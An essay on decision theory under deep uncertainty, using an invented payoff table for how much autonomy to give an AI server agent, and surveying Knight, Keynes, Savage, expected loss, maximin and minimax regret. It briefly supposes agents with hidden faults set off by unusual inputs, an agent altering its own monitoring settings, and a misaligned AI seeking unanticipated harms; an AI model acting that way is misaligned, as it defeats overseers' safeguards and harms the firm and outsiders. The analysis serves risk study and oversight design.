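# Decision-making under deep uncertainty when severe failures have no frequency data

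## The decision problem and the terms it needs

Decision-making under deep uncertainty is part of decision analysis, the study of how to choose among options whose results depend on facts outside the chooser's control. The ordinary method is to multiply each possible loss by its probability, add the products to get the expected loss, and choose the option with the smallest expected loss. This works well for an insurer covering houses against fire, because the insurer has records of many houses. It is much harder to apply to a severe failure, meaning one whose harm is large and hard to reverse, when nobody has data on how often such failures occur. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, describes runaway AI as having no precedent and global pandemics from novel viruses as too rare for their likelihood to be estimated. Farber adds that decision science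 does not yet have a consensus method for either.

### Risk and uncertainty

Discussions usually start from a distinction that two economists drew independently in 1921. Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) sorts probability judgments into three kinds to explain why businesses earn profits. A priori probabilities come from calculation, like the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die. Statistical probabilities come from counting, like the share of buildings in a region that burn each year. Estimates have neither basis. Knight's example is a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can judge how the extension will turn out and how far to trust that judgment, but there are too few similar extensions to tabulate. Knight used "risk" for the first two kinds of probability and "uncertainty" for estimates.

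Counting matters in business because it lets a firm group its cases. A champagne maker loses a nearly constant share of bottles to bursting, so it can treat the breakage as a cost, like labour or materials, and pass it on to the customer. A firm cannot do this with a loss that would finish it, even if it knows the exact probability, because it would have no later years over which to average the loss. Knight noticed this too, and wrote that the only decision an intelligent person might treat as absolutely isolated is one that stakes "one's whole fortune (or his life)". A severe failure with no record therefore poses two separate problems: its probability is unknown, and later good years cannot make up for the loss. More data would supply the probability but would not make the loss easier to absorb.

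Knight thought the difference between risk and uncertainty was a matter of degree. Nothing is wholly unique, so anyone can form a class of "similar" cases if they define similarity loosely enough, and real situations fall everywhere between a life-insurance table and a one-off judgment. Knight also held that a person facing a single decision acts the same way whether or not the chance is measurable. The person settles on a fraction, so many successes in so many trials, and acts on it as on any other probability. That view is surprising given how famous the distinction is, and it is close to what defenders of best-guess probabilities still argue.

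Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, treated probability as a matter of logic. A probability is the degree of belief that the evidence justifies, and often the evidence justifies no number. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London would quote a rate for practically anything, but Keynes argued that a quote shows only that the underwriter expects the premium to exceed the risk. In August 1912, Lloyd's rates for insuring against the election of Wilson, Taft and Roosevelt as US president were 60, 30 and 20 per cent. Because these add up to 110, a broker who sold equal cover against all three was sure of a 10 per cent profit, whatever the real chances. The rates on the Waratah, a ship that vanished in South African waters, went from 75 to 83 to 78 per cent as unidentified wreckage was found or someone recalled a ship that had drifted helpless for two months and survived. Keynes doubted that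 anything in the evidence fixed those figures. He also thought that some probabilities cannot even be ranked. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and whether to take an umbrella is an arbitrary choice.

Ramsey (1922) was unpersuaded by Keynes's non-numerical probabilities. He compared Keynes to a surveyor who gives a mountain hidden in mist a "non-numerical height" because he cannot see whether it is taller than the others. Ramsey's point was that a number may exist even if we cannot see it, but someone who must decide without knowing the number is in much the same position either way. A middle course is to work with a range. Zappia (2023), in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 Years*, argues that Keynes's non-numerical probabilities let us treat people as if they held intervals instead of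 single figures. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls uncertainty "bounded" when we know only that a chance lies within a range, such as 10 to 20 per cent. Bounded uncertainty can be close to risk, as with a range of 1.99 to 2 per cent, or close to pure uncertainty, as with a range of 1 to 99 per cent.

Writers on this subject most often quote a later passage, from Keynes's article *The General Theory of Employment* (1937). Keynes wrote that roulette is not uncertain in the relevant sense, but the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead are. He wrote of such matters, "We simply do not know." (Sunstein misdates these words to 1921.) Keynes added that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had made a proper calculation. He plainly thought this a pretence. Much of the disagreement between methods of choice is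 over whether the pretence is harmful.

### Deep uncertainty, and what it means to have no frequency data

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of long-term planning from the US research institute RAND, gives the standard definition of deep uncertainty. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the models that describe how the system works, the probabilities of its key variables, and the value of the possible outcomes. If the parties agree on what they want, uncertainty is deep when they can list plausible futures but do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely each future is or how the system works.

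The definition includes disagreement, which goes beyond Knight, who wrote mostly about a single judge. Suppose a firm's security team is confident that a new system has a dangerous fault and the vendor is equally confident that it has none. Each side has a probability, but the firm, which has to act on behalf of both, is still in deep uncertainty because they disagree.

The uncertainty is worse when nobody can complete the list of futures. *Dark Speculation* (2025), on the analysis of risks from the most advanced AI, uses the term "radical uncertainty" for this condition and points out that some of the relevant events cannot even be conceived. Any method that begins from a list of futures can therefore miss relevant events. A large and varied list reduces this risk, but nobody can say by how much.

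Frequency data for a failure counts how often it happened and how often it could have happened. Dividing the first count by the second gives an estimate of the failure rate, the chance of a severe failure per action or per run of the system. This method works well for liver damage caused by drugs. A laboratory test or scan identifies each case, the hospital records it, and researchers pool the records until they can state the chance of harm for a given treatment and dose. *Dark Speculation* uses this example to show how much of this process is missing for AI.

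Sometimes there is no frequency data because the event has never occurred. A flawless system would complete a thousand runs without failure, but a system that fails once in ten thousand runs would also do so about nine times in ten. Statistical methods can estimate how far a clean record narrows the range of possible failure rates, but the record cannot establish the exact rate.

In other cases a record exists, but it belongs to a different system. When an AI developer replaces the underlying model, a customer connects new tools, or users start sending new kinds of requests, somebody has to decide whether the earlier runs still count, which is Knight's problem of loose classes again. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) proposes that a sequence of actions may count as low-risk when it is "sufficiently similar" to one that experience has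 shown to carry very low risk. That is sensible, but it depends entirely on how much similarity is sufficient, and the same paper concedes that no one can be certain about sequences of thousands or millions of optimised actions. Sunstein adds that when many parts interact, knowing each part does not tell us how they will behave together, a problem that would remain even if the system never changed.

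Experts asked for a probability will usually give one, but the percentage does not show how much evidence lies behind it. Sunstein repeats an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, who remarked that a political scientist could be brought to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, and asked whether anyone would contemplate acting on it. An engineer's guess about next year's server failures surely deserves more respect, but it would also be given as a percentage.

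### How much autonomy for a server agent?

A firm wants an AI agent to run its servers. An agent is a program that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions itself. This one restarts machines, moves data, changes settings and deletes what it classifies as waste. The firm has to set the agent's autonomy level, which is how much the agent may do without a person's approval. Each possible level is a policy, the general term for any option being compared.

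- APPROVAL: a person approves every action.
- BOUNDED: a person approves only the actions that the firm classes as irreversible.
- FULL: nobody approves anything.

BOUNDED has a counterpart in public policy. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on Britain's approach to AI regulation, suggests that the government may want to require explicit human approval for certain types of action by agents. The proposal to regulate by autonomous operation instead considers the whole sequence of actions an agent takes, rather than each action separately. This difference matters because a long series of steps can do lasting damage even if a person could have undone each step individually.

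The firm does not know what kind of agent it has, and distinguishes three scenarios. A scenario is one complete description of how the facts outside the decision-maker's control might be. (Lempert and colleagues use the word for such a description combined with a choice of strategy. The narrower sense keeps what the firm chooses apart from what it merely faces.)

- SOUND: the agent has no severe fault.
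- RARE TRIGGER: the agent has a fault that unusual inputs set off.
- HIDDEN FAULT: the agent has a fault that also shows in actions the firm thought reversible.

A decision table puts policies in rows and scenarios in columns, and each cell holds the result of one policy in one scenario. Thoma's *Decision Theory* traces the standard form to the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 work. Here the cells give the firm's net result in millions of dollars a year, after counting savings, staff time and the cost of any failure.

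| Policy | SOUND | RARE TRIGGER | HIDDEN FAULT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| APPROVAL | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| BOUNDED | 8 | 4 | −8 |
| FULL | 10 | −40 | −100 |

The numbers are invented and are not evidence about real agents. In SOUND, checking has no benefit, and having a person review every action reduces the firm's earnings from 10 million to 2 million. In RARE TRIGGER, most of the dangerous actions fall in the class that the firm calls irreversible. BOUNDED requires a person to review that class, so the firm still earns 4 million, whereas under FULL it loses 40 million. In HIDDEN FAULT, the classification misses some of the harmful actions. BOUNDED lets these through without review, and the firm loses 8 million, compared with 2 million under APPROVAL.

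The firm would learn little about which column it is in from a few months without incident, since an agent with a rare trigger can behave just like a sound one until the trigger comes. The firm also cannot look up how often agents of this sort turn out to be sound, so it is in the same position as Knight's manufacturer.

Three columns are few. Savage imagined a "grand world" table that would include everything relevant to the chooser, but nobody can fill one in. Thoma reports a test from the philosopher James Joyce for the "small world" tables that people actually use: relying on one is rational to the extent that the chooser has good reason to believe the grand table would give the same answer. This condition is hard to meet for the server agent. HIDDEN FAULT combines faults that a careful reviewer would catch at once with faults that no reviewer would notice, and if the firm split the column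 in two, APPROVAL might look much worse in one half. Money is also a coarse measure, because it leaves out harm to outsiders unless somebody puts a price on it, and because losing 100 million dollars may be far more than ten times as bad as losing 10 million if the larger loss bankrupts the firm.

### Dominance and regret

Some choices don't require probabilities. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. In Sunstein's example, a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, but nobody can say how likely any point in that range is. The regulation should go ahead because its benefits exceed its cost at every point in the range. Similarly, if the server firm had a fourth policy with results of 6, 3 and −10, it could rule that policy out because BOUNDED does better in all three columns.

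Dominance does not eliminate any of the original three policies. FULL is strictly best in SOUND, BOUNDED in RARE TRIGGER and APPROVAL in HIDDEN FAULT, and no other policy can dominate one that is strictly best in some case. The firm therefore needs a further principle to choose among them.

Regret is one of the quantities that such principles use. In a given scenario, a policy's regret is the gap between its result and the result of the best policy for that scenario. If *v*(*a*, *s*) is the result of policy *a* in scenario *s*, then

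$$R(a,s) = \max_b v(b,s) - v(a,s)$$

where *b* ranges over all the policies on offer. The calculation goes column by column. The best result in SOUND is 10, so the regrets there are 10 − 2 = 8 for APPROVAL, 10 − 8 = 2 for BOUNDED and 0 for FULL. In RARE TRIGGER the best result is 4, and FULL has a regret of 4 − (−40) = 44. In HIDDEN FAULT the best that the firm can do is lose 2 million, so BOUNDED has a regret of −2 − (−8) = 6 and FULL one of 98.

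| Regret | SOUND | RARE TRIGGER | HIDDEN FAULT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| APPROVAL | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| BOUNDED | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| FULL | 0 | 44 | 98 |

Regret in this sense is a calculated quantity, not a feeling, and it differs from loss. APPROVAL loses money in HIDDEN FAULT but has no regret there, because no available policy would have done better. In SOUND it makes money but has a regret of 8. If HIDDEN FAULT cost the firm a further 50 million under every policy, each payoff in that column would fall by 50 and the regrets would not change. So regret measures only the part of a bad result that the choice of policy could have changed. It is open to argument whether that is the right part to care about when the loss may be ruinous.

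### Three views of how to choose

Most people who have thought about problems like the firm's hold one of three views. Some think the firm should estimate the missing probabilities as best it can and then minimise expected loss. They reason that anyone who acts is in effect betting at some odds, and should do so openly and consistently.

Others would not base the choice on such a guess. They would guard against the worst result in each row of the payoff table or against the largest regret. Sunstein understands the appeal of this approach for potentially catastrophic risks, including AI, but warns that removing the worst case can mean giving up large benefits or creating new uncertain risks.

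Lempert and colleagues would begin by replacing the three columns with hundreds or millions. They would look for a policy that does reasonably well compared with its rivals across most of them, and would expect the firm to revise it as information came in. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that the usual reliance on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions under deep uncertainty.

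## Weighting losses by best-guess probabilities

People who favour expected loss think the firm should choose a probability even though it has no failure rate to look up, because otherwise its choices are likely to be inconsistent. Savage gave the main argument for this in 1954. Earlier theorists took the probabilities as given, as in a lottery, and used a person's choices to work out how much they valued each outcome. As *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains, Savage derived both the probabilities and the values from preferences.

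His axioms are conditions on those preferences. For the server firm they come to roughly the following (a further axiom covers policies with infinitely many possible outcomes):

- The firm can rank any two policies, and its rankings never run in a circle.
- If two policies have the same result in some scenario, that scenario plays no part in the choice between them.
- If the firm prefers one outcome to another, it does so whichever scenario is true.
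- If the firm would rather win a small prize in the event of SOUND than in the event of RARE TRIGGER, it would also choose SOUND for a large prize.
- The firm cares about at least some differences between outcomes.
- The firm can divide the scenarios so finely, for instance by adding a long series of coin tosses to each, that changing the outcome in any one piece would not reverse a preference.

Savage proved that anyone who meets all these conditions chooses as if they had assigned a probability to every scenario and a utility (a number for how much it matters) to every outcome, then picked the policy with the highest expected utility. The proof doesn't require a record of past failures. Broome (1999) makes this point in *Valuing Policies in Response to Climate Change* about the climate, where objective probabilities are often missing.

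### Does every choice imply odds?

Suppose a director of the firm says that nobody can know how likely a fault is, then signs off on FULL. With the payoffs in the table, FULL is better than BOUNDED only if RARE TRIGGER has a probability below about 4.3 per cent, even if HIDDEN FAULT is impossible. The director has therefore made a bet that only makes sense at certain odds, without stating any. Someone could narrow the odds further by asking the director to choose between winning a prize if the agent turns out to have a hidden fault and winning the same prize if a coin lands heads seven times in a row, which has a chance of 1 in 128. Defenders of expected loss conclude that the firm should write its odds down, so that colleagues can challenge them and the firm uses the same odds in its next decision.

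Inconsistent odds can also cost people money. For example, anyone who thought all three Lloyd's rates on the 1912 election were fair and bought equal cover at each would have lost money.

But people do not always choose as if they had odds. Farber describes the classic experiment, in which one urn holds half red and half blue balls and another holds the two colours in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the known urn whether the winning colour is red or blue. Preferring it for red suggests that they think the unknown urn is less than half red, and preferring it for blue suggests that they think it is less than half blue, which cannot both be true. A follower of Savage would call this a mistake. Farber thinks it may be one in the laboratory but is more reasonable outside it, where people may doubt the description of the bet because the urn might also contain green balls or the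 prize might never arrive. So the claim that every choice implies odds is true of people who obey the axioms, but someone who rejects an axiom has no new reason to accept it.

In *A Small Chance of Disaster* (2013), Broome concedes that there are genuine reasons for doubt about expected utility theory, and that the only sound justification he knows is to defend its axioms one by one. He keeps the theory because he thinks it is nearer the truth than its rivals. In a 2012 work quoted in *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020), he advises people to stick with expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values".

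### Working the payoff table

Let *p* be the probability of RARE TRIGGER and *q* the probability of HIDDEN FAULT, which leaves 1 − *p* − *q* for SOUND. The table gives net results, so the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one with the highest expected result. For simplicity, the calculation treats every dollar as equally important. FULL earns 2 million more than BOUNDED in SOUND, 44 million less in RARE TRIGGER and 92 million less in HIDDEN FAULT. Its expected advantage, in millions of dollars a year, is therefore

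$$2(1-p-q) - 44p - 92q = 2 - 46p - 94q$$

and FULL beats BOUNDED only if 46*p* + 94*q* is below 2.

| Guess | APPROVAL | BOUNDED | FULL | Best policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| *p* = 1%, *q* = 0.5% | 1.97 | 7.88 | 8.95 | FULL |
| *p* = 4%, *q* = 1% | 1.92 | 7.68 | 6.90 | BOUNDED |

APPROVAL does much worse than BOUNDED under both guesses. It does better only if the firm gives HIDDEN FAULT a probability above one third, or above one half if the firm rules out RARE TRIGGER. Justifying human approval of every action therefore requires a very pessimistic view of the agent, a different loss table, or a different decision rule.

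The method can also be used to estimate how much more information is worth. If the firm could learn which scenario it was in before choosing, it would pick FULL, BOUNDED or APPROVAL accordingly, and its expected result under the first guess would rise from 8.95 to 9.88 million dollars. It should therefore pay up to 930,000 dollars a year for a perfect test, and less for an imperfect one. Formal models of how much to delegate to an AI involve similar comparisons with more variables.

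The problem is that the two guesses are close. One engineer expects 1 in 100 agents to have a rare trigger and another expects 4, and the firm has no experience with agents of this kind from which to judge who is right.

### Making a probability without a record

One way to produce a probability when there are no counts is structured expert judgement, a set of rules for asking people who know the subject. The analyst defines the event exactly, asks each expert separately for a single figure and a range, and combines the answers by a rule fixed in advance. In the version associated with the mathematician Roger Cooke, the experts also answer test questions whose answers the analyst knows. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should. But the test questions have to come from areas where answers exist, and an engineer who is well calibrated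 about disk failures may not be about hidden faults in a new kind of agent.

Fault trees and event trees break the question into smaller ones. A fault tree starts from the failure and works back to the combinations of causes that would produce it. An event tree starts from a first mishap and works forward through the safeguards, each of which may hold or fail. The analyst gives each branch a probability and multiplies along the path. This helps because some branches, such as a failed backup, may have records even though the failure at the end of the path has none.

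Two engineers on the same panel could arrive at the firm's two guesses using the same small probability tree. Suppose an agent is in RARE TRIGGER if it came out of training with a fault that unusual inputs set off and the firm's tests missed it. One engineer puts the chance of such a fault at 10 per cent and the chance that the tests missed it at 10 per cent, which gives 1 per cent for RARE TRIGGER. A colleague puts both at 20 per cent, which gives 4 per cent. For HIDDEN FAULT, they agree that 5 per cent of agents come out of training with this kind of fault, but they still disagree about the tests, so the first gets 0.5 per cent and the second 1 per cent. They differ by a factor of two on two inputs, and as a result one of them should choose FULL and the other BOUNDED. Failure-free test runs could narrow the range of some of these inputs.

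Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the analyst has understood how the branches are connected. If two safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, independently, both fail together once in ten thousand times. If one in ten failures of the first has a cause that also disables the second, both fail about once in a thousand times, but the tree looks the same. An agent that can change its own monitoring settings is an obvious candidate for such a shared cause.

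The firm then has to combine the answers. Averaging the two engineers' guesses gives 2.5 and 0.75 per cent, which selects FULL by 145,000 dollars a year, a tiny margin for a choice that could cost 100 million. The result can also depend on the type of average. If nine of ten engineers say 1 and 0.5 per cent and the tenth says 20 and 10, the most common answer selects FULL, but the mean, 2.9 and 1.45 per cent, selects BOUNDED. If the firm gives the engineers equal weight, it must use the mean to calculate expected loss, so the "best guess" in this method is the mean rather than the likeliest figure. Broome makes a related complaint that climate reports concentrate on the most likely amount of warming when an unlikely amount may matter more.

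According to Mogensen and Thorstad, much of the resistance to this method comes from the worry that the best policy on one's own guess may be terrible on other probabilities that the evidence does not exclude. In the firm's case, if the right figures were 10 and 5 per cent, FULL would be worse than BOUNDED by 7.3 million a year in expectation, but choosing BOUNDED when FULL was better never costs more than 2 million. A defender of expected loss would answer that a firm which takes the higher figures seriously should include them in its average. That is a good answer if the firm can say how much weight they deserve, but otherwise it has the same problem with the weights as it had with the original probabilities.

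### Is the precision invented?

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) criticises the fashion among AI researchers for exchanging estimates of "P(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10 per cent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford contrasts this with the work of Philip Tetlock, who made forecasters accountable by defining the event precisely, setting a deadline and waiting, a method that nobody can use to score a forecast of human extinction.

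Harford describes a partial remedy. A project that involves Tetlock asks AI forecasters about disasters of increasing size. The smallest would kill a thousand people or cost a billion pounds, and the largest would kill one person in ten worldwide. People can observe the smaller losses, which may be informative about the larger ones. The forecasters put the chance of AI killing around a billion people below 0.5 per cent by 2030 and below 5 per cent by 2050. The server firm could similarly ask its engineers to forecast minor mishaps and check how accurate the forecasts were, though an agent with a rare trigger might have very few minor mishaps before a major one.

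The objection is weaker against a decision than against a headline figure. The firm doesn't need to know whether *p* is 1.0 or 1.3 per cent, only whether 46*p* + 94*q* is above or below 2. If every engineer's figures fell on the same side, neither their disagreements nor the false decimal places would affect the choice. But the two engineers' figures fall on opposite sides, so I think Harford's complaint is justified in this case, because the choice of policy depends on a difference that nobody can support with evidence.

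Harford's other example is harder to answer. Planners at a mainframe computer maker carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not think seriously about the form it would take, which turned out to include laptops and game consoles. Their forecast could have been exactly right and still of little use. For the firm, the equivalent mistake would be to refine *p* and *q* while leaving out a fourth scenario.

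### Prices from insurers

An insurer's price looks like a better source than a conversation because the insurer has money at stake when it names a figure. The usual model multiplies the expected number of events a year, λ, by the average loss per event, ξ, to get the expected annual loss, λξ. The insurer then adds its expenses and a margin for being wrong. A premium of 1.5 million dollars to cover a loss of 100 million therefore suggests that the underwriter puts the chance of that loss below 1.5 per cent, but it doesn't show how far below.

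Insurers often doubt that they can cover large AI losses, in part because they lack reliable data on AI incidents, Econofact reports. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to price events that have not happened. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who acts, in what order and where. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the story is over a given period and how much it would cost. The agency adds the result to its running estimate of total risk, publishes both and starts on another story. Each round puts a price on an event that nobody had imagined before.

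The results are proofs about a mathematical model, and nobody has yet tried the full procedure. In the model, an analyst who does not speculate notices each imagined risk *k* only with some probability π<sub>*k*</sub>, and so underestimates the expected annual loss by

$$\sum_k (1-\pi_k)\,\lambda_k\,\xi_k$$

If underwriters expect a $100 million failure once in a hundred years, it adds $1 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst with a 30 per cent chance of noticing that failure will leave out an average of $700,000 a year. The analyst will also underestimate how widely losses could vary. Both errors are largest in the early rounds, and the agency should stop when another round would cost more than it is worth.

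The formula measures the analyst's error against the speculators' estimate, not against the true risk. It shows that leaving out a risk gives a lower total than counting it, which is obvious. Whether the higher total is more accurate depends on the underwriters, and the model assumes that their errors about the size of losses average to zero. A sceptic would question this assumption, since no catastrophe has occurred to correct those errors.

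Separating the storytellers from the underwriters is the more useful idea, because a vivid story tends to seem likely, and underwriters who did not write it are freer to give it a very low probability. The paper's proof of this benefit assumes that underwriters judge frequency better as the imagined calamity gets larger, which may be optimistic. The paper also acknowledges that catastrophes may cluster or trigger one another, and that a misaligned AI might prefer harms nobody has written down, so some stories should perhaps stay secret.

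Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, want the government to run the same exercise for AI that the US Treasury already runs for terrorism. In 2002 Congress created a federal programme to share the cost of terrorism insurance, and since 2016 the Treasury has sent insurers an annual "data call" about an imaginary attack. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. For an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the estimated loss was more than 240 billion dollars. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90 per cent respond. The programme costs 4 to 7 million dollars a year.

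The exercise would cost little and would probably teach insurers a good deal. But the Treasury asks how much the attack would cost, and the proposal does not mention it asking how likely the attack is. An AI version could help the server firm improve the −100 in its table, but not the 0.5 per cent. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes, but underwriters would also have to estimate probabilities to do this, as *Dark Speculation* recommends. The recovery of terrorism insurance since 2001 does not show that insurers learned to estimate the odds, because the government pays most of the losses above a threshold.

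### When the worst cases dominate

Even with agreed probabilities, the expected loss may be infinite. Suppose that a loss of $10 million has a 1 in 100 chance, and that a loss ten times larger is always only five times less likely. The $10 million loss adds $100,000 to the expected loss, the $100 million loss adds $200,000, the $1 billion loss adds $400,000, and the total grows without limit. If a loss ten times larger were instead twenty times less likely, each contribution would be half the previous one and the total would approach $200,000. A distribution has a "fat tail" when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get larger.

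Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that we should expect fat tails when data are scarce. We have to infer how widely outcomes vary from the outcomes we have seen, and a limited sample cannot rule out that they vary much more. Allowing for this fattens the tail. If people's aversion to loss also grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero, the expected loss can be infinite. Where this result, the "dismal theorem", holds, comparing expected losses is useless. To show that the problem was practical, Weitzman combined 22 studies of the climate with a rough allowance for gases released by thawing soils. He estimated a 5 per cent chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C, and called these figures "unbelievably crude".

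Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that a fat tail is not enough. In his simplified version, the probability density of a very low consumption level *c* is proportional to *c*<sup>*k*</sup>, so a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. Utility is *c*<sup>1−α</sup>/(1 − α), where α is above 1 and measures aversion to risk. Near zero, density times utility behaves like −*c*<sup>*k*+1−α</sup>, and the expected value is finite only if

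$$k + 2 - \alpha > 0$$

It is finite with α = 2.5 and *k* = 1.5 but not with α = 3.5 and *k* = 1. The theorem therefore needs a very fat tail, very strong risk aversion, or some of both. Nordhaus examined past collapses in consumption and found the tail too thin for the theorem to apply. In a later test by Anthoff and Tol (2021), two of three climate-economy models did not support it, but the third did when the distant future was weighted nearly as heavily as the present. A pooled analysis of published estimates could not reject the theorem.

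Nordhaus also objected that the unlimited aversion would require society to pay 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid that might reduce consumption to zero, however small the chance, even 1 in 10^1,000,000. Savage's last condition excludes such preferences because it requires that changing the outcome in a small enough part of the possibilities cannot reverse a choice. Broome rejects them more simply, arguing that there is a limit to how bad anything here can be because we are a finite species on a finite planet.

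A limit makes the sum finite, but the sum is still hard to estimate. Weitzman avoided the infinity by putting a price on the loss of civilisation, and found that the answer then depended heavily on that price. Broome shows that the answer also depends heavily on what we count. A 1 in 100 chance of billions of deaths amounts to tens of millions of expected deaths, about as many as he expects from the climate change that is likely to happen, so the catastrophe doesn't dominate the total. It might if we also count the tens of trillions of future people who would never exist, but many of us do not think that failing to create people is bad.

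The largest loss in the server firm's table is 100 million. Suppose we add a scenario in which FULL causes 100 billion dollars of damage, mostly to outsiders, while BOUNDED still loses only 8 million. Under the guess that favoured FULL, BOUNDED becomes the better policy once the new scenario's probability exceeds about 1 in 93,000, which no panel could reliably distinguish from 1 in 500,000. But the size of the disaster matters only to the extent that the choice of policy affects it, as Nordhaus pointed out about the dismal theorem. If the harmful action looked reversible, BOUNDED would allow it too, and the new scenario would give the firm no reason to prefer BOUNDED to FULL. It would instead be a reason to require approval for every action, and APPROVAL would become the best of the three policies at a probability of about 1 in 14,000.

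## Guarding against the worst case or the greatest regret

Other rules let the firm choose without a best-guess probability for each scenario. Maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule use the payoff table without any probabilities. Maxmin expected utility uses a range of probabilities instead of a single guess.

### Maximin

The maximin rule picks the policy whose worst result is least bad:

$$\max_a \min_s v(a,s)$$

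The worst results in the firm's table are −2 for APPROVAL, −8 for BOUNDED and −100 for FULL, so maximin selects APPROVAL. (Info-gap analysis, a later method, is formally a version of the same rule.)

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule for experimenters who must make a decision from a sample. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) accepted that an experimenter who knows the probability of each state of the world can minimise the average loss. But often those probabilities don't exist or the experimenter doesn't know them, and Wald thought it reasonable then to minimise the largest expected loss. He compared the problem to a game in which Nature picks the state and the experimenter picks the procedure, neither knowing the other's choice. He conceded that Nature isn't actually trying to hurt anyone, and claimed only that it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if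 it were. The assumption fits better when there is a real opponent, such as an attacker searching for the input that sets off a rare trigger.

Three years before he published his axioms, Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" and complained that following it can mean ignoring evidence. The server firm would run into this problem if it had a test that agents with a hidden fault fail nine times in ten and all other agents pass. An obvious plan is to use BOUNDED if the agent passes and APPROVAL if it fails. In HIDDEN FAULT, this plan averages 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−8) = −2.6 million. APPROVAL without any test gives −2 million in that column, so maximin rules out the plan. Even if the test caught 999 faulty agents in 1,000, the plan would average −2.006 million and still be ruled out. A firm that follows maximin would therefore keep a person approving every action until it could rule out HIDDEN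 FAULT completely, however good the agent's record was.

### Minimax regret

Savage proposed applying the same caution to regret instead. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_a \max_s \left[\max_b v(b,s) - v(a,s)\right]$$

The largest regrets are 8 for APPROVAL, 6 for BOUNDED and 98 for FULL, so the rule selects BOUNDED. It would also select the plan with the test, which maximin rejected. That plan has a regret of 2 in SOUND, 0 in RARE TRIGGER and 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 in HIDDEN FAULT, so the largest regret falls from 6 to 2.

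The economist Charles Manski has made the fullest modern case for minimax regret. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), he argues that the largest regret measures how much worse a decision could turn out because the chooser doesn't know the true state. If a policy's largest regret is small, the policy is close to the best in every state. Minimax regret also leads to sensible choices with data from medical trials. When a trial gives each treatment to equal numbers of patients, the rule comes close to choosing the treatment that did better, whereas the choice under maximin doesn't depend on the results.

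*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) gives another example. A planner knows how well the current policy serves people, on a scale from 0 to 1, and learns from a vote how many of them would prefer a new policy, but not how strongly. A planner using maximin keeps the current policy whatever the vote, while one using minimax regret adopts the new policy if the share who prefer it is larger than average welfare under the current one. If average welfare is 0.6, more than 60 per cent must prefer the new policy.

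The argument matters most when more data would not settle which theory is true. If some people never answer a survey, for example, a larger survey will produce more missing answers as well as more replies. Scientists often respond by picking a single theory because it is simple or because it survived a significance test. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler theories are more likely to be true. He would keep every credible theory as a separate scenario and choose the policy whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest. He and two colleagues applied this method to climate policy, where several dozen groups run their own models and nobody can show which is best. The server firm has the same difficulty telling SOUND from RARE TRIGGER. The method covers only the scenarios on the list, and Manski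 calls the resulting choice reasonable, not optimal.

Minimax regret can also recommend a mixture. Suppose the evidence shows only that treatment A saves between 40 and 70 per cent of patients and treatment B between 30 and 90 per cent. Maximin picks A. But giving everyone A could cost up to 50 percentage points (if A saves 40 per cent and B 90), and giving everyone B could cost up to 40, so minimax regret picks B. If the planner can split the patients, Manski's formula assigns B to a fraction

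$$\frac{U_B-L_A}{(U_B-L_A)+(U_A-L_B)} = \frac{50}{50+40} = \frac{5}{9}$$

where *L* and *U* are the lower and upper ends of each range. The split reduces the largest possible cost to about 22 points. The firm could similarly put a third of its servers under APPROVAL and the rest under BOUNDED, which reduces its largest regret from 6 to 4. This works only if the harm is proportional to the number of servers, and a fault that spread from one server to the rest would defeat it.

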